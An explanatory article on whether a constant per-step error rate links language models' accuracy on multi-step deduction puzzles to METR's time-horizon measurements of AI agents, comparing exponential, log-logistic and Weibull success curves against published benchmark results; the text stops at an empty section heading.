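# Per-step error compounding in long deductions and AI agent task horizons

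## What are the two kinds of evidence, and why might one error rate link them?

Error compounding is the loss of reliability as a task takes more steps, each of which can go wrong. If a worker gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, a ten-step job comes out right about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job about 37%. The same worry applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

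The first kind of evidence comes from giving language models logic puzzles that need more and more inferences and recording how accuracy changes. The second comes from testing AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task on their own. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A single error rate might explain both results, but the puzzle studies measure length by the number of inferences, while the agent studies measure it by how long the task takes people.

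### Length in a deduction and in a software task

Suppose that Tam is a florp, every florp is a drun, every drun is a mivet, and every mivet is blue. Is Tam blue? (The nonsense words prevent anyone from answering from general knowledge.) To reach the answer, one infers that Tam is a drun, then a mivet, then blue. The *deduction depth*, written d, is the number of inferences on the shortest chain from the given facts to the conclusion, so here d is 3. Depth depends little on the amount of text. Adding twenty rules about zorps would leave d at 3. Adding the single rule that every florp is a mivet would reduce d to 2, because one could then skip the inference that Tam is a drun.

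One example task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is munge_data, from the test suite of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do. The agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from sample files. The task's length is 56 minutes. This is its *human time*, written t, which is how long a skilled person needs, not a count of steps or the agent's own running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

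For both kinds of evidence, a *step* is one unit of work that must be right for the answer to be right. Studies count different things as steps (tokens, inferences, turns in a conversation, human minutes), so the unit always needs stating. The *per-step accuracy*, p, is the chance of doing a step correctly given that all the earlier steps were correct, and the error rate is 1 − p. The definition includes this condition because a model may behave differently after making a mistake.

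The *hazard* is the rate of failing at the next moment or step, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to death or breakdown. In the deduction about Tam, the hazard at each inference is 1 − p. In munge_data, it is a rate per minute of human working time, so "minute 40" means the part of the work that a person would reach after 40 minutes, however long the agent takes to get there. If the hazard is constant, an agent that has reached minute 40 without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first.

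An agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which its fitted success rate equals a stated level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define this formally in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For a fixed population of tasks, they take the agent's average chance of success over tasks of each human time t. If this average always falls as t grows, the 50% horizon, T50, is the one value of t at which it equals 50%. The 80% horizon, T80, is defined the same way. They estimate a T50 of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

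### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues measured AI systems by human working time, an approach they credit Richard Ngo (2023) with proposing. They began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single actions that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Ninety-seven, from a collection named HCAST, are software, machine-learning and security tasks that take a minute to thirty hours. The remaining seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more.

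Most published analyses use that version. In November 2026, METR issued an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

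METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Without this restriction, there would be little reason to compare long tasks with deductions, in which later steps also depend on earlier ones.

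The human times come from contractors, mostly with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or security. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR recorded screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on the logarithmic scale that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. RE-Bench tasks are an exception and count as eight hours by design. Of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and the failed attempts are excluded from the human times.

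Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not obtain a valid human time in this way for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The gap is widest among the long tasks, where METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31. The length axis is therefore partly an estimate, but METR's regression treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend looks fairly robust. But a link with deduction requires knowing how many minutes apart a given agent's errors are, and that is less certain.

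How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on issues from METR's own code repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR's human times reflect how long a competent newcomer takes.

On the agents' side, METR runs each agent on each task several times, about eight in the original study and six more recently. A scoring program marks the result. Some tasks have graded scores, and for these METR sets a pass mark at roughly human performance, so that every run ends as a plain success or failure. (An agent that does most of the work and stops short of the mark gets nothing.)

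METR then fits a logistic regression for each agent. A regression of this type finds the S-shaped curve that best predicts a yes-or-no outcome from some number, and the number here is the logarithm of human time, so that going from 1 minute to 10 counts for as much as going from 1 hour to 10. Tasks from large families of near-variants get less weight each. With natural logarithms, Kwa and colleagues' equation comes to

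success = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β).

The fit chooses T50 and β. When t equals T50 the fraction t/T50 is 1, so success is one half whatever the value of β, and that is how METR reads off the 50% horizon. The slope β fixes how sharply success falls around that point. For any other success rate q, one solves the equation for t, as in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and obtains

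t = T50 × (1/q − 1)^(1/β).

If T50 is 60 minutes and β is 1, for instance, T80 is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's program added a penalty term to this fit, which affected the horizons METR had published.

A 50% horizon does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

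Kwa and colleagues adapted the logistic curve from item response theory, the statistics of exams, where it relates a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly to the question's difficulty. They replaced difficulty with the time a human takes to do the task. The curve isn't based on a theory of how agents fail, and its equation has no steps over which errors could compound. If agents do fail at a constant rate per minute of human time, the true curve is exponential and the logistic is at best an approximation.

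### Where the compounding argument came from

The argument that errors compound predates the data on AI agents and was first made about tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace it to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and three co-authors on what is now called exposure bias. A language model is trained to predict each next token from correct text, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. An early mistake can therefore put the model in a situation its training did not prepare it for, which may lead to more mistakes.

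In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, stated the best-known version of this worry. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He concluded that models which write token by token are "doomed". The formula is simpler than the mechanism that Bengio and his co-authors described, since it leaves out any tendency of one error to make the next more likely. It holds only if errors are independent, occur at the same rate everywhere, and the model never recovers from one.

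Arbuzov and colleagues think that all of this fails for tokens. Models often correct themselves partway through an answer, and many slips (a clumsy synonym, say) do no harm. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues (2024) in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. So they split the n tokens into k key ones, with error rate e_key, and the rest, with a much lower rate e_non, and write the chance of a correct answer as roughly

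(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

If k grows more slowly than n, reliability falls more slowly than LeCun's formula implies, and if k stops growing, reliability levels off. They describe this as a synthesis, not a derivation, and nobody has yet measured the three quantities together on one benchmark.

Errors can still compound under this objection. When e_non is zero, the formula becomes (1 − e_key)^k, which is LeCun's formula with decisions in place of tokens. If Arbuzov and colleagues are right, the token was a poor choice of step, and a better unit would be one in which every step matters. The inferences on the shortest chain of a deduction are an obvious candidate. Human minutes are another, and the philosopher Toby Ord used them to analyze METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each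 minute the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decay.

### What a shared rate would make possible

Measuring horizons takes a lot of work. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each new model, METR has to carry out about a thousand agent runs and check them for cheating, which usually takes one to two weeks or longer. Even then, estimates of the longest horizons are imprecise. In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, and it regards any figure above 16 hours on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite as unreliable. METR also can't measure horizons at high success rates. To find a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

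A program can write thousands of deduction puzzles at any depth and mark the answers, and nobody has to be timed. If the error rate on inferences also applied to agents' work, a laboratory could measure p in an afternoon, convert inferences into minutes, and forecast how often an agent would finish a week-long project, or how short a task must be for the agent to get it right 99% of the time.

For that to work, three things must hold. Accuracy on deductions must fall by a constant factor with each added inference, so that going from depth 3 to depth 4 reduces accuracy by the same proportion as going from depth 30 to depth 31. Agents' success rate must fall by a constant factor with each added minute of human time, in the fifth hour as in the first. And each minute must correspond to a fixed number of inferences. At a per-step accuracy of 99%, the chance of success falls to one half after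 about 69 inferences. If a model with that accuracy has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, then a minute of human work must correspond to about 1.15 inferences, and that number must be the same for other tasks and other models.

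## What does a constant per-step error rate predict?

If a model's per-step accuracy is p, a fraction p of its runs get the first inference about Tam right. A fraction p of those also get the second right, which leaves p² of all runs correct, and the third inference leaves p³. On a chain of d inferences,

success = p^d.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, each added step multiplies its chance of success by p. When p is 0.9, the model gets 73% of three-step deductions right and 4% of thirty-step ones. The logarithm of the success rate at depth d is d × ln p, so a constant error rate gives a straight line on a graph of log accuracy against depth.

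Human time doesn't come in separate steps, so the formula for agents uses the hazard. Let λ be the hazard per minute, and cut a task of t minutes into n equal pieces. If the pieces are short, the agent fails in each with probability of about λt/n, and gets through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches

success = exp(−λt).

This is the same curve as p^d, with λ equal to −ln p per step. An accuracy of 99% per step corresponds to a hazard of 0.01005. Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the chance of getting through one 60-minute task equals the chance of getting through six 10-minute tasks in a row, so it doesn't matter how one divides the task. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 70% of half-hour tasks should succeed on 49% of one-hour tasks.

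### How far an agent gets at a given error rate

To find the length H at which success has fallen to some level s, one solves p^H = s and gets

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state this as their Proposition 1, rounding up to a whole step. Without the rounding, it gives these lengths:

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | at 80% | at 90% | at 99% |
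|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 692.8 | 223.0 | 105.3 | 10.0 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.693/(1 − p). Halving a small error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Going from 1% errors to 0.5% moves it from 69 steps to 138. The same happens at every success level, because s appears only in the numerator. (In the continuous formula the doubling is exact. In the stepwise one it is slightly more than a doubling, and the excess grows with the error rate: going from 20% errors to 10% moves the 50% horizon from 3.1 steps to 6.6.)

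Sinha and colleagues conclude that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can still produce large gains in horizon. Raising accuracy by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.07 steps to the 50% horizon of a model at 90%, but 7.7 steps at 99%. When a model improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second accuracy gain is half the first, yet the horizon doubles each time. The argument depends on p staying constant throughout the task, which it did not in their experiments.

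The ratio between two horizons of the same agent doesn't depend on the error rate at all. It is the ratio of the logarithms of the two success levels, so

T80 = (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) × T50 = 0.322 × T50.

By the same rule, T90 is 0.152 of T50, T99 is about 1/69 of it and T99.9 about 1/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. This is a strong prediction because the constant-hazard model has only one parameter, so one measured horizon determines all the others.

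A constant error rate also predicts that the horizons at different success levels will double at the same pace, since halving λ doubles them all. Kwa and colleagues estimated doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. This agreement is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it looks, because any success curve that keeps its shape and only shifts along a logarithmic time axis as agents improve would give the same result.

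### What the formula assumes

Five assumptions go into p^d, and they fail in different ways.

The compounding argument assumes that every step is necessary. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) sets it out for a prompt with a single correct response, where any wrong token does spoil the answer, but most writing can tolerate some errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead uses an error budget, in which errors add up and the output stays acceptable until their total exceeds the budget. If the budget allows exactly one error, the probability of success is p^d + d(1 − p)p^(d−1), where p is the per-step accuracy and d is the number of steps. At 99% accuracy and 69 steps, that is 85%, compared with 50% when any error is fatal. Because the first error only uses up the allowance, the hazard starts near zero and rises as more runs use up theirs, and T80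 becomes about half of T50.

The argument is usually stated as also requiring independent errors, but this matters less than it seems. In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) study questions that need several facts in sequence. They write the chance of success as the product of the accuracies at each step, each conditional on all the earlier steps being right. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds however the errors depend on one another. Independence matters when someone measures accuracy on isolated inferences and raises it to a power. A model might get 99% of inferences right when the premises are in the question, but only 97% when it has just written one of the premises itself. Then 0.99^d would be too optimistic, though 0.97^d might still be accurate.

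The chance of getting every step right is a power of a single success rate only if the error rate is constant. Otherwise, it is the product of the different per-step success rates. For example, ten steps at 99% accuracy followed by ten at 95% give a 54% chance of success, compared with 82% for twenty steps at 99%. Wan and colleagues offer a reason to expect such a change. An answer written in one pass can hold only a limited amount of information, and they assume that the amount a question requires grows by a constant factor with each extra fact in the chain. Once that amount exceeds the capacity, the best attainable accuracy falls steeply. Accuracy would then stay high for a few steps and drop suddenly, whereas with a constant error rate the largest loss in percentage points comes at the first step.

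Short chains are a poor test of whether the per-step error rate is constant. If each step has the same error rate ε, the probability that all n steps are correct is (1 − ε)^n, which Wan and colleagues approximate by the straight line 1 − nε. At a 1% error rate, the power formula gives 90.4% after ten steps and the line gives 90%. After 69 steps, they give 50% and 31%. An experiment that stops at ten steps could not distinguish them unless the error rate were much higher.

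The formula also supposes that nothing is repaired, and here the kind of repair makes a difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a procedure that checks the result of each step, keeps the first result that passes, and abandons the task if R attempts in a row fail the check. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that a result which passes is wrong. Over N steps the chance of success is then at least

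[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

In the paper's worked example, the check rejects half of all attempts, R is 12, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, which gives a success probability of more than 95.6% over 100 steps. This lower bound still decays exponentially in N, so checking and retrying can change the rate of decay but not the shape of the curve. More retries don't reduce the errors that the check lets through, because α does not depend on R.

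Going back to fix an earlier mistake does change the shape. Suppose that at each step a correct run goes wrong with probability e, and a run that has gone wrong comes right again with probability r. The chance of being right after d steps is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^d.

If the agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step (e) and a 4% chance of correcting an existing one (r), success levels off at 80% however long the chain. Success can fall only slightly under a constant error rate if the agent keeps correcting its mistakes. The formula p^d gives the chance that the agent never makes a mistake in d steps.

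Finally, the prediction requires knowing the number of steps. In a puzzle, the depth d is known by construction, although a model may take a longer route than the shortest chain. For agents, the number of steps is unknown, so the time a human needs is used as a proxy. If half of all one-hour tasks contain 10 steps and half contain 128, the average is 69. But at 99% accuracy per step, the success rate over these tasks is 59%, not 50%, because the short tasks' success rate is further above 50% than the long tasks' rate is below it. For longer tasks with the same mix, the gap widens, and the overall success rate falls more slowly than an exponential.

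### Adjusting for yes/no questions

Many deduction puzzles ask for a yes or a no, and a model that has lost the thread will still be right half the time. If a broken chain ends in a guess, accuracy is p^d from the runs that got through plus half of the rest, which comes to

accuracy = (1 + p^d) / 2.

A model that always answers no after a failed step has the same average accuracy as one that guesses at random, provided that the correct answer is yes for half the questions. For questions with m equally likely options, the floor is 1/m and accuracy is 1/m + (1 − 1/m)p^d.

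Some puzzles behave differently. A coin starts heads up, ten people in turn either flip it or leave it, and the question is whether it ends heads up. A model that misreads one turn gets the wrong answer, but if it misreads two turns the errors cancel. Here it is right whenever it has made an even number of errors. Write a for its accuracy after some number of turns. After one more turn it is right if it was right and read the turn correctly, or was wrong and misread it, so the new accuracy is pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). Twice this, minus one, equals (2p − 1)(2a − 1). The quantity 2a − 1 starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor 2p − 1 at each turn, which gives

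accuracy = (1 + (2p − 1)^d) / 2.

(This is also the repair formula above with e and r both equal to 1 − p.)

In both cases, a constant error rate produces a straight line when twice the accuracy minus 1 is plotted on a log scale, but the same slope corresponds to a different error rate under each formula. If a model scores 75% at depth 10, the guessing formula gives an error rate of 6.7% per step, and the flipping formula gives half that, 3.35%. Using the raw accuracy without this correction would give 2.8%, and the flattening of accuracy near 50% on the deepest puzzles would look as though the model had stopped making errors. A yes/no test also has no 50% horizon, since accuracy never falls below one half. The comparable point is the depth at which accuracy falls to 75% under the guessing formula.

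### The rival curves

METR's log-logistic curve, success = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), has two numbers to fit where the exponential has one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which considers both curves for mathematical programming puzzles, describes the second number as the price of not committing to exponential decay. It lets the ratio between horizons vary:

T80 / T50 = 4^(−1/β).

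A lower β gives a smaller ratio. To reproduce the constant-hazard ratio of 0.322, β would have to be 1.22.

One can also compare how steeply the curves fall at the 50% point, on the logarithmic time axis that METR uses. The log-logistic falls there at a rate of β/4 per unit of ln t. The exponential can be written as exp(−ln 2 × t/T50), and its rate of fall at the same point is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. Setting the two equal gives

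β = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39.

This differs from 1.22 because the curves are not the same shape, and no value of β makes them agree everywhere. On either measure, a fitted β near or below 1 is shallower than a constant hazard predicts. (Software can hide this. METR's regression, as Nguyen and Fithian write it, takes the logarithm of time to base 2, and one has to divide its slope by ln 2 to get the β used here. A slope of 0.69 in that form is a β of 1.)

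The Weibull curve, success = exp(−(t/s)^κ), becomes the exponential when κ = 1. Hamilton (2026) proposed it for METR's data and compares a rising hazard (κ above 1) to a car part wearing out, and a falling hazard (κ below 1) to infant mortality, where those who survive the early period face less risk afterwards. The ratio T80/T50 is 0.322^(1/κ), which is 0.24 for a κ of 0.8 and 0.15 for a κ of 0.6.

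The log-logistic also implies that the hazard changes during a task. When β is 1, the hazard is 1/(T50 + t), so an agent that has reached its 50% horizon faces half the risk per minute that it faced at the start. The hazard falls throughout for any β up to 1. For β above 1, it rises and then falls, peaking at about half of T50 when β is 1.39.

But the hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Arbuzov and colleagues consider the case where the number of key tokens grows only as the square root of an answer's length. Success then follows a Weibull curve with κ = 1/2, even though every key token carries the same risk. If the number of key tokens grows as the logarithm of the length, success falls as a power of the length, as it does in the log-logistic model for very long tasks.

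### Why the curves agree in the middle and part in the tails

The following table compares four curves with the same T50. The exponential and the log-logistic with β = 1.39 have the same slope at that point. The Weibull with κ = 0.72 and the log-logistic with β = 1 share a shallower slope there.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1.39 | Weibull, κ = 0.72 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
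| T50/100 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| T50/10 | 93.3% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| T50/2 | 70.7% | 72.3% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T50 | 25.0% | 27.7% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 × T50 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| T80/T50 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Between half and twice T50, the curves in each pair are never more than 3 percentage points apart. Fitting adjusts a curve's location and slope, and two smooth curves that share both can differ only slightly nearby. Hamilton likewise found the Weibull and log-logistic horizons almost equal for success rates between 20% and 80%.

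On short tasks, the exponential's failure rate is proportional to task length, so a task a tenth as long fails a tenth as often. The log-logistic's failure rate is proportional to length raised to the power β, and the Weibull's to length raised to the power κ. A task a tenth as long fails about one twenty-fourth as often under the log-logistic with β at 1.39, and about a fifth as often under the Weibull with κ at 0.72. On long tasks, doubling the length squares the exponential's success rate but multiplies the log-logistic's by a fixed factor, about 0.38 for a β of 1.39. So at ten times T50, the log-logistic still predicts about one success in 25, while a constant hazard predicts one in a thousand.

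These differences are large in relative terms, but they concern rare events. If METR ran an agent once on each of 228 tasks, all one hundredth as long as the agent's T50, a constant hazard would predict between one and two failures in total, and the log-logistic with the same slope would predict fewer than one. Telling the curves apart would take thousands of runs.

Errors unrelated to length make this harder still. The log-logistic puts success on very short tasks so close to 100% that a few stray failures there can flatten the whole fitted curve, lowering β even if the hazard per minute is constant. METR finds that models do occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and it tried multiplying the curve by 0.995 to allow for this. In a deduction experiment, a similar allowance would lower the line of log accuracy against depth without changing its slope.

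A low β can therefore reflect occasional slips, a hazard that declines within a task, or a mixture of easier and harder tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned his constant-hazard hypothesis in favor of a declining hazard. But Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves over many tasks cannot establish how the hazard changes within a single task.

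## Does accuracy on longer deductions fall by a constant factor per step?

Testing whether each added step removes the same share of a model's remaining successes requires puzzles that a program can lengthen without changing what each step involves. Several groups have published results from such puzzles since 2025. Some report the exponential decay (p^d) that a constant factor per step would produce, while others find that accuracy holds up for many steps and then drops.

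### Exponential decay in mazes and tracking tasks

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) makes the clearest claim of exponential decay. It describes a maze to a model in short sentences (an open door connects rooms A1 and B1, key 5 is in room E4) and asks for the list of actions that takes Bob to Alice. The length L is the number of actions on the correct route, including picking up keys and unlocking doors. A run succeeds only if its actions match that route exactly, so one wrong action fails the run, which is also the assumption behind p^d. In the main experiment, every maze had 40 by 40 rooms and two keys. Each model attempted 40 mazes at each length, five times per maze.

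To the success rates they fitted

success = exp(−L/L0),

which is the constant-hazard curve with a hazard of 1/L0 per action. L0 ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to 85.7 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. Per-action accuracy is exp(−1/L0), and success reaches one half at a length of 0.693 × L0. So Gemini gets 98.8% of actions right and has a half-length of 59 actions, while Llama gets 54% right and has a half-length of 1.1.

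The success rates fall along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the fitting method favors this result. Ramezanali and colleagues first fitted an ordinary straight line, then refitted it with weights derived from the inverse square of each point's distance from the first line, so the points already close to that line counted most. Another of their experiments, with mazes of the same size and number of keys, provides a rough check. Gemini solved over 70% of the mazes with routes of 40 to 60 actions, whereas the fitted curve gives 63% at 40 actions and 50% at 60. Accuracy at moderate lengths seems higher than the curve implies, which would happen if accuracy fell slowly at first and faster later.

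The timing of first errors is a bigger problem for a constant error rate. With a constant rate, an error at step 5 would be equally likely in a 20-step maze and an 80-step maze. Ramezanali and colleagues found that errors at early steps were substantially more likely in the longer mazes, and conclude that this contradicts a fixed failure probability per step. The rate could still be constant within any one maze, but it would then depend on the maze's length, so no single rate would describe a model.

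*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models keep track of a changing situation over 5 to 50 updates. In the first task, a model rotates and shifts a three-by-three grid of numbers. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and the model must work out what each new tie implies for the other agents. Each model had 40 trials at each depth, for a total of 6,000.

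The paper fits p^N to accuracy, with a separate p for each model and task. The three best models had a p between 0.92 and 0.93 on the grid task, a half-length of nine or ten steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.987 on the variables task, a half-length of 53. According to the paper, the curve explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on these two tasks and leaves no systematic misfit. The table below compares the curve with the results by depth, and each cell gives the predicted accuracy and then the observed accuracy, in percent.

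| Depth | Gemini 2.0 Flash, grid | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grid | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, variables | DeepSeek, variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 / 65 | 69 / 58 | 94 / 98 | 79 / 38 |
| 10 | 48 / 55 | 48 / 25 | 88 / 90 | 63 / 30 |
| 20 | 23 / 10 | 23 / 8 | 77 / 68 | 40 / 53 |
| 30 | 11 / 10 | 11 / 10 | 68 / 58 | 25 / 35 |
| 40 | 5 / 8 | 5 / 8 | 59 / 58 | 16 / 18 |
| 50 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 10 | 52 / 55 | 10 / 13 |

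An accuracy measured over 40 trials can easily be off by 10 or 15 points, so the curve fits well for Gemini on the grid and for Claude on the variables. It fits the other two columns poorly. Claude's accuracy on the grid falls much faster than predicted up to depth 20 and then stops falling. The curve explains about a quarter of the variation there, not 90%. DeepSeek was more accurate at depth 20 than at depth 5, and a flat line at its average accuracy would fit its results better than p^N.

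Some of these successes may include wrong steps. Chapra and colleagues compared each model's written working with the correct sequence of states and found that 14.5% of correct answers came after an error in the working. For Claude on the grid, the figure was 21%.

On the third task, 1,953 of 2,000 attempts failed. At depth 5, Claude scored 35%, Gemini 33%, DeepSeek 20% and the other two models almost zero. At depth 10, Claude scored 5% and the others scored zero. Chapra and colleagues treat this collapse as different in kind from the decline on the other tasks. It may be, since one new alliance can change the relations among many of the 45 pairs of agents, which makes each update laborious. But a high constant error rate would produce a similar pattern. At a constant rate, a model with 35% accuracy after 5 steps should have 12% after 10 and 4% after 15. They put Claude's half-length at 4.7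 steps and say that this matches the depth at which its observed accuracy crosses 50%, although they tested no depth below 5. Distinguishing a sudden collapse from a fast exponential decline would require results at depths 1 to 4.

The paper also calls p^N optimistic because one error corrupts later steps. This doesn't follow, because p applies only to runs with no error so far, and further errors can't make a failed run worse.

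### Accuracy that holds up and then drops

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested more recent models on a task closer to the deduction about Tam. A model reads a program in Prolog, a language of facts and rules, and must say whether a query can be proved from it. A typical rule is that p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X and s holds of X, so the model must also keep track of the order of the objects. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so the model never has to backtrack. Eight models answered 200 queries at each even depth from 0 to 22, half of them provable.

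All eight models started with accuracy near 100%. Most declined sharply after depth 10, and several fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but it got worse between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and had fallen to 67% at depth 20.

A constant error rate per level can't produce this curve, because accuracy would fall fastest at the shallowest depths. If GPT-5.5 had a constant error rate that brought it to 67% at depth 20, that rate would be 5.3% per level after correcting for guessing, and accuracy would be 90% at depth 4, 79% at depth 10 and 71% at depth 16. Its accuracy stayed near the ceiling for longer than that before falling to 67%, so the error rate per level must rise with depth.

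The paper reports average accuracy for four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models) of 99% at depths 0 and 2, 98% at depth 4, 84% at depth 8 and 70% at depth 10. After the correction for guessing, these averages imply an error rate of 1.4% per level between depths 2 and 4, and 24% per level between depths 8 and 10. Averaging over stronger and weaker models can't explain this rise, because if each model had its own constant error rate, the weaker ones would fail first and average accuracy would fall more and more slowly. But part of the decline occurred because the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of output tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

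The same acceleration appears at much lower error rates. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a random list of equalities between up to 144 variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. Depth is the number of equalities in the shortest chain linking the two. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, answered about 0.04% of queries incorrectly at depth 3 and about 0.78% at depth 7. Zheng and colleagues describe this as geometric growth and take it as a sign of "multiplicative error accumulation".

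The reported error does grow geometrically, roughly doubling at each level. With a constant error rate per level, it would grow far more slowly, because rare errors add up roughly in proportion to depth. An error of 0.04% at depth 3 would become 0.09% at depth 7, less than an eighth of the observed error. Guessing after a failed step doesn't change this comparison, since it halves both figures. Between depths 3 and 7, the error rose by 0.185 percentage points per level, about 14 times the rate over the first three levels. The exact multiple is uncertain because 0.04% is only four errors in 10,000 queries, but sampling noise would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

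Longer text is unlikely to explain this particular rise. With 144 variables, the longest paths occur when the list has only about 70 equalities, compared with about 360 in a list long enough to connect nearly all the variables.

### Answering "no" when the chain is lost

In the Prolog study by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, most models increasingly answered "unprovable" as depth grew, although half the queries were provable at every depth. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It also correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but identified the missing fact in its reasoning in only 11% of those cases. GPT-5.5 identified the missing fact in 34 of its 84 correct rejections. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a query, it typically began the proof correctly but then reported a fact as missing when the program contained it.

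On a balanced test this bias gives the same average accuracy as guessing, but it matters a great deal on other tests. In the equality puzzles, a query has a depth only if a path exists, so the right answer at every depth is yes. DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode was wrong on 4.4% of these queries at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and about 85% by depth 3. A model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so the last figure is not near-random, as Zheng and colleagues describe it. One would expect such a high error rate from a model that answers no whenever the list doesn't contain the equality itself. The errors also don't compound at a constant rate, since 4.4% per step would give 8.6% at depth 2.

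Provable queries are the better test of whether accuracy falls by a constant factor per step. A model that loses track of the deduction and answers "no" gets them wrong, so accuracy on them should, without any correction for guessing, be close to p^d, where p is the accuracy per step and d is the number of steps. On an unprovable query, "no" is correct whether the model found the gap in the deduction or gave up.

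### When depth changes how a model answers

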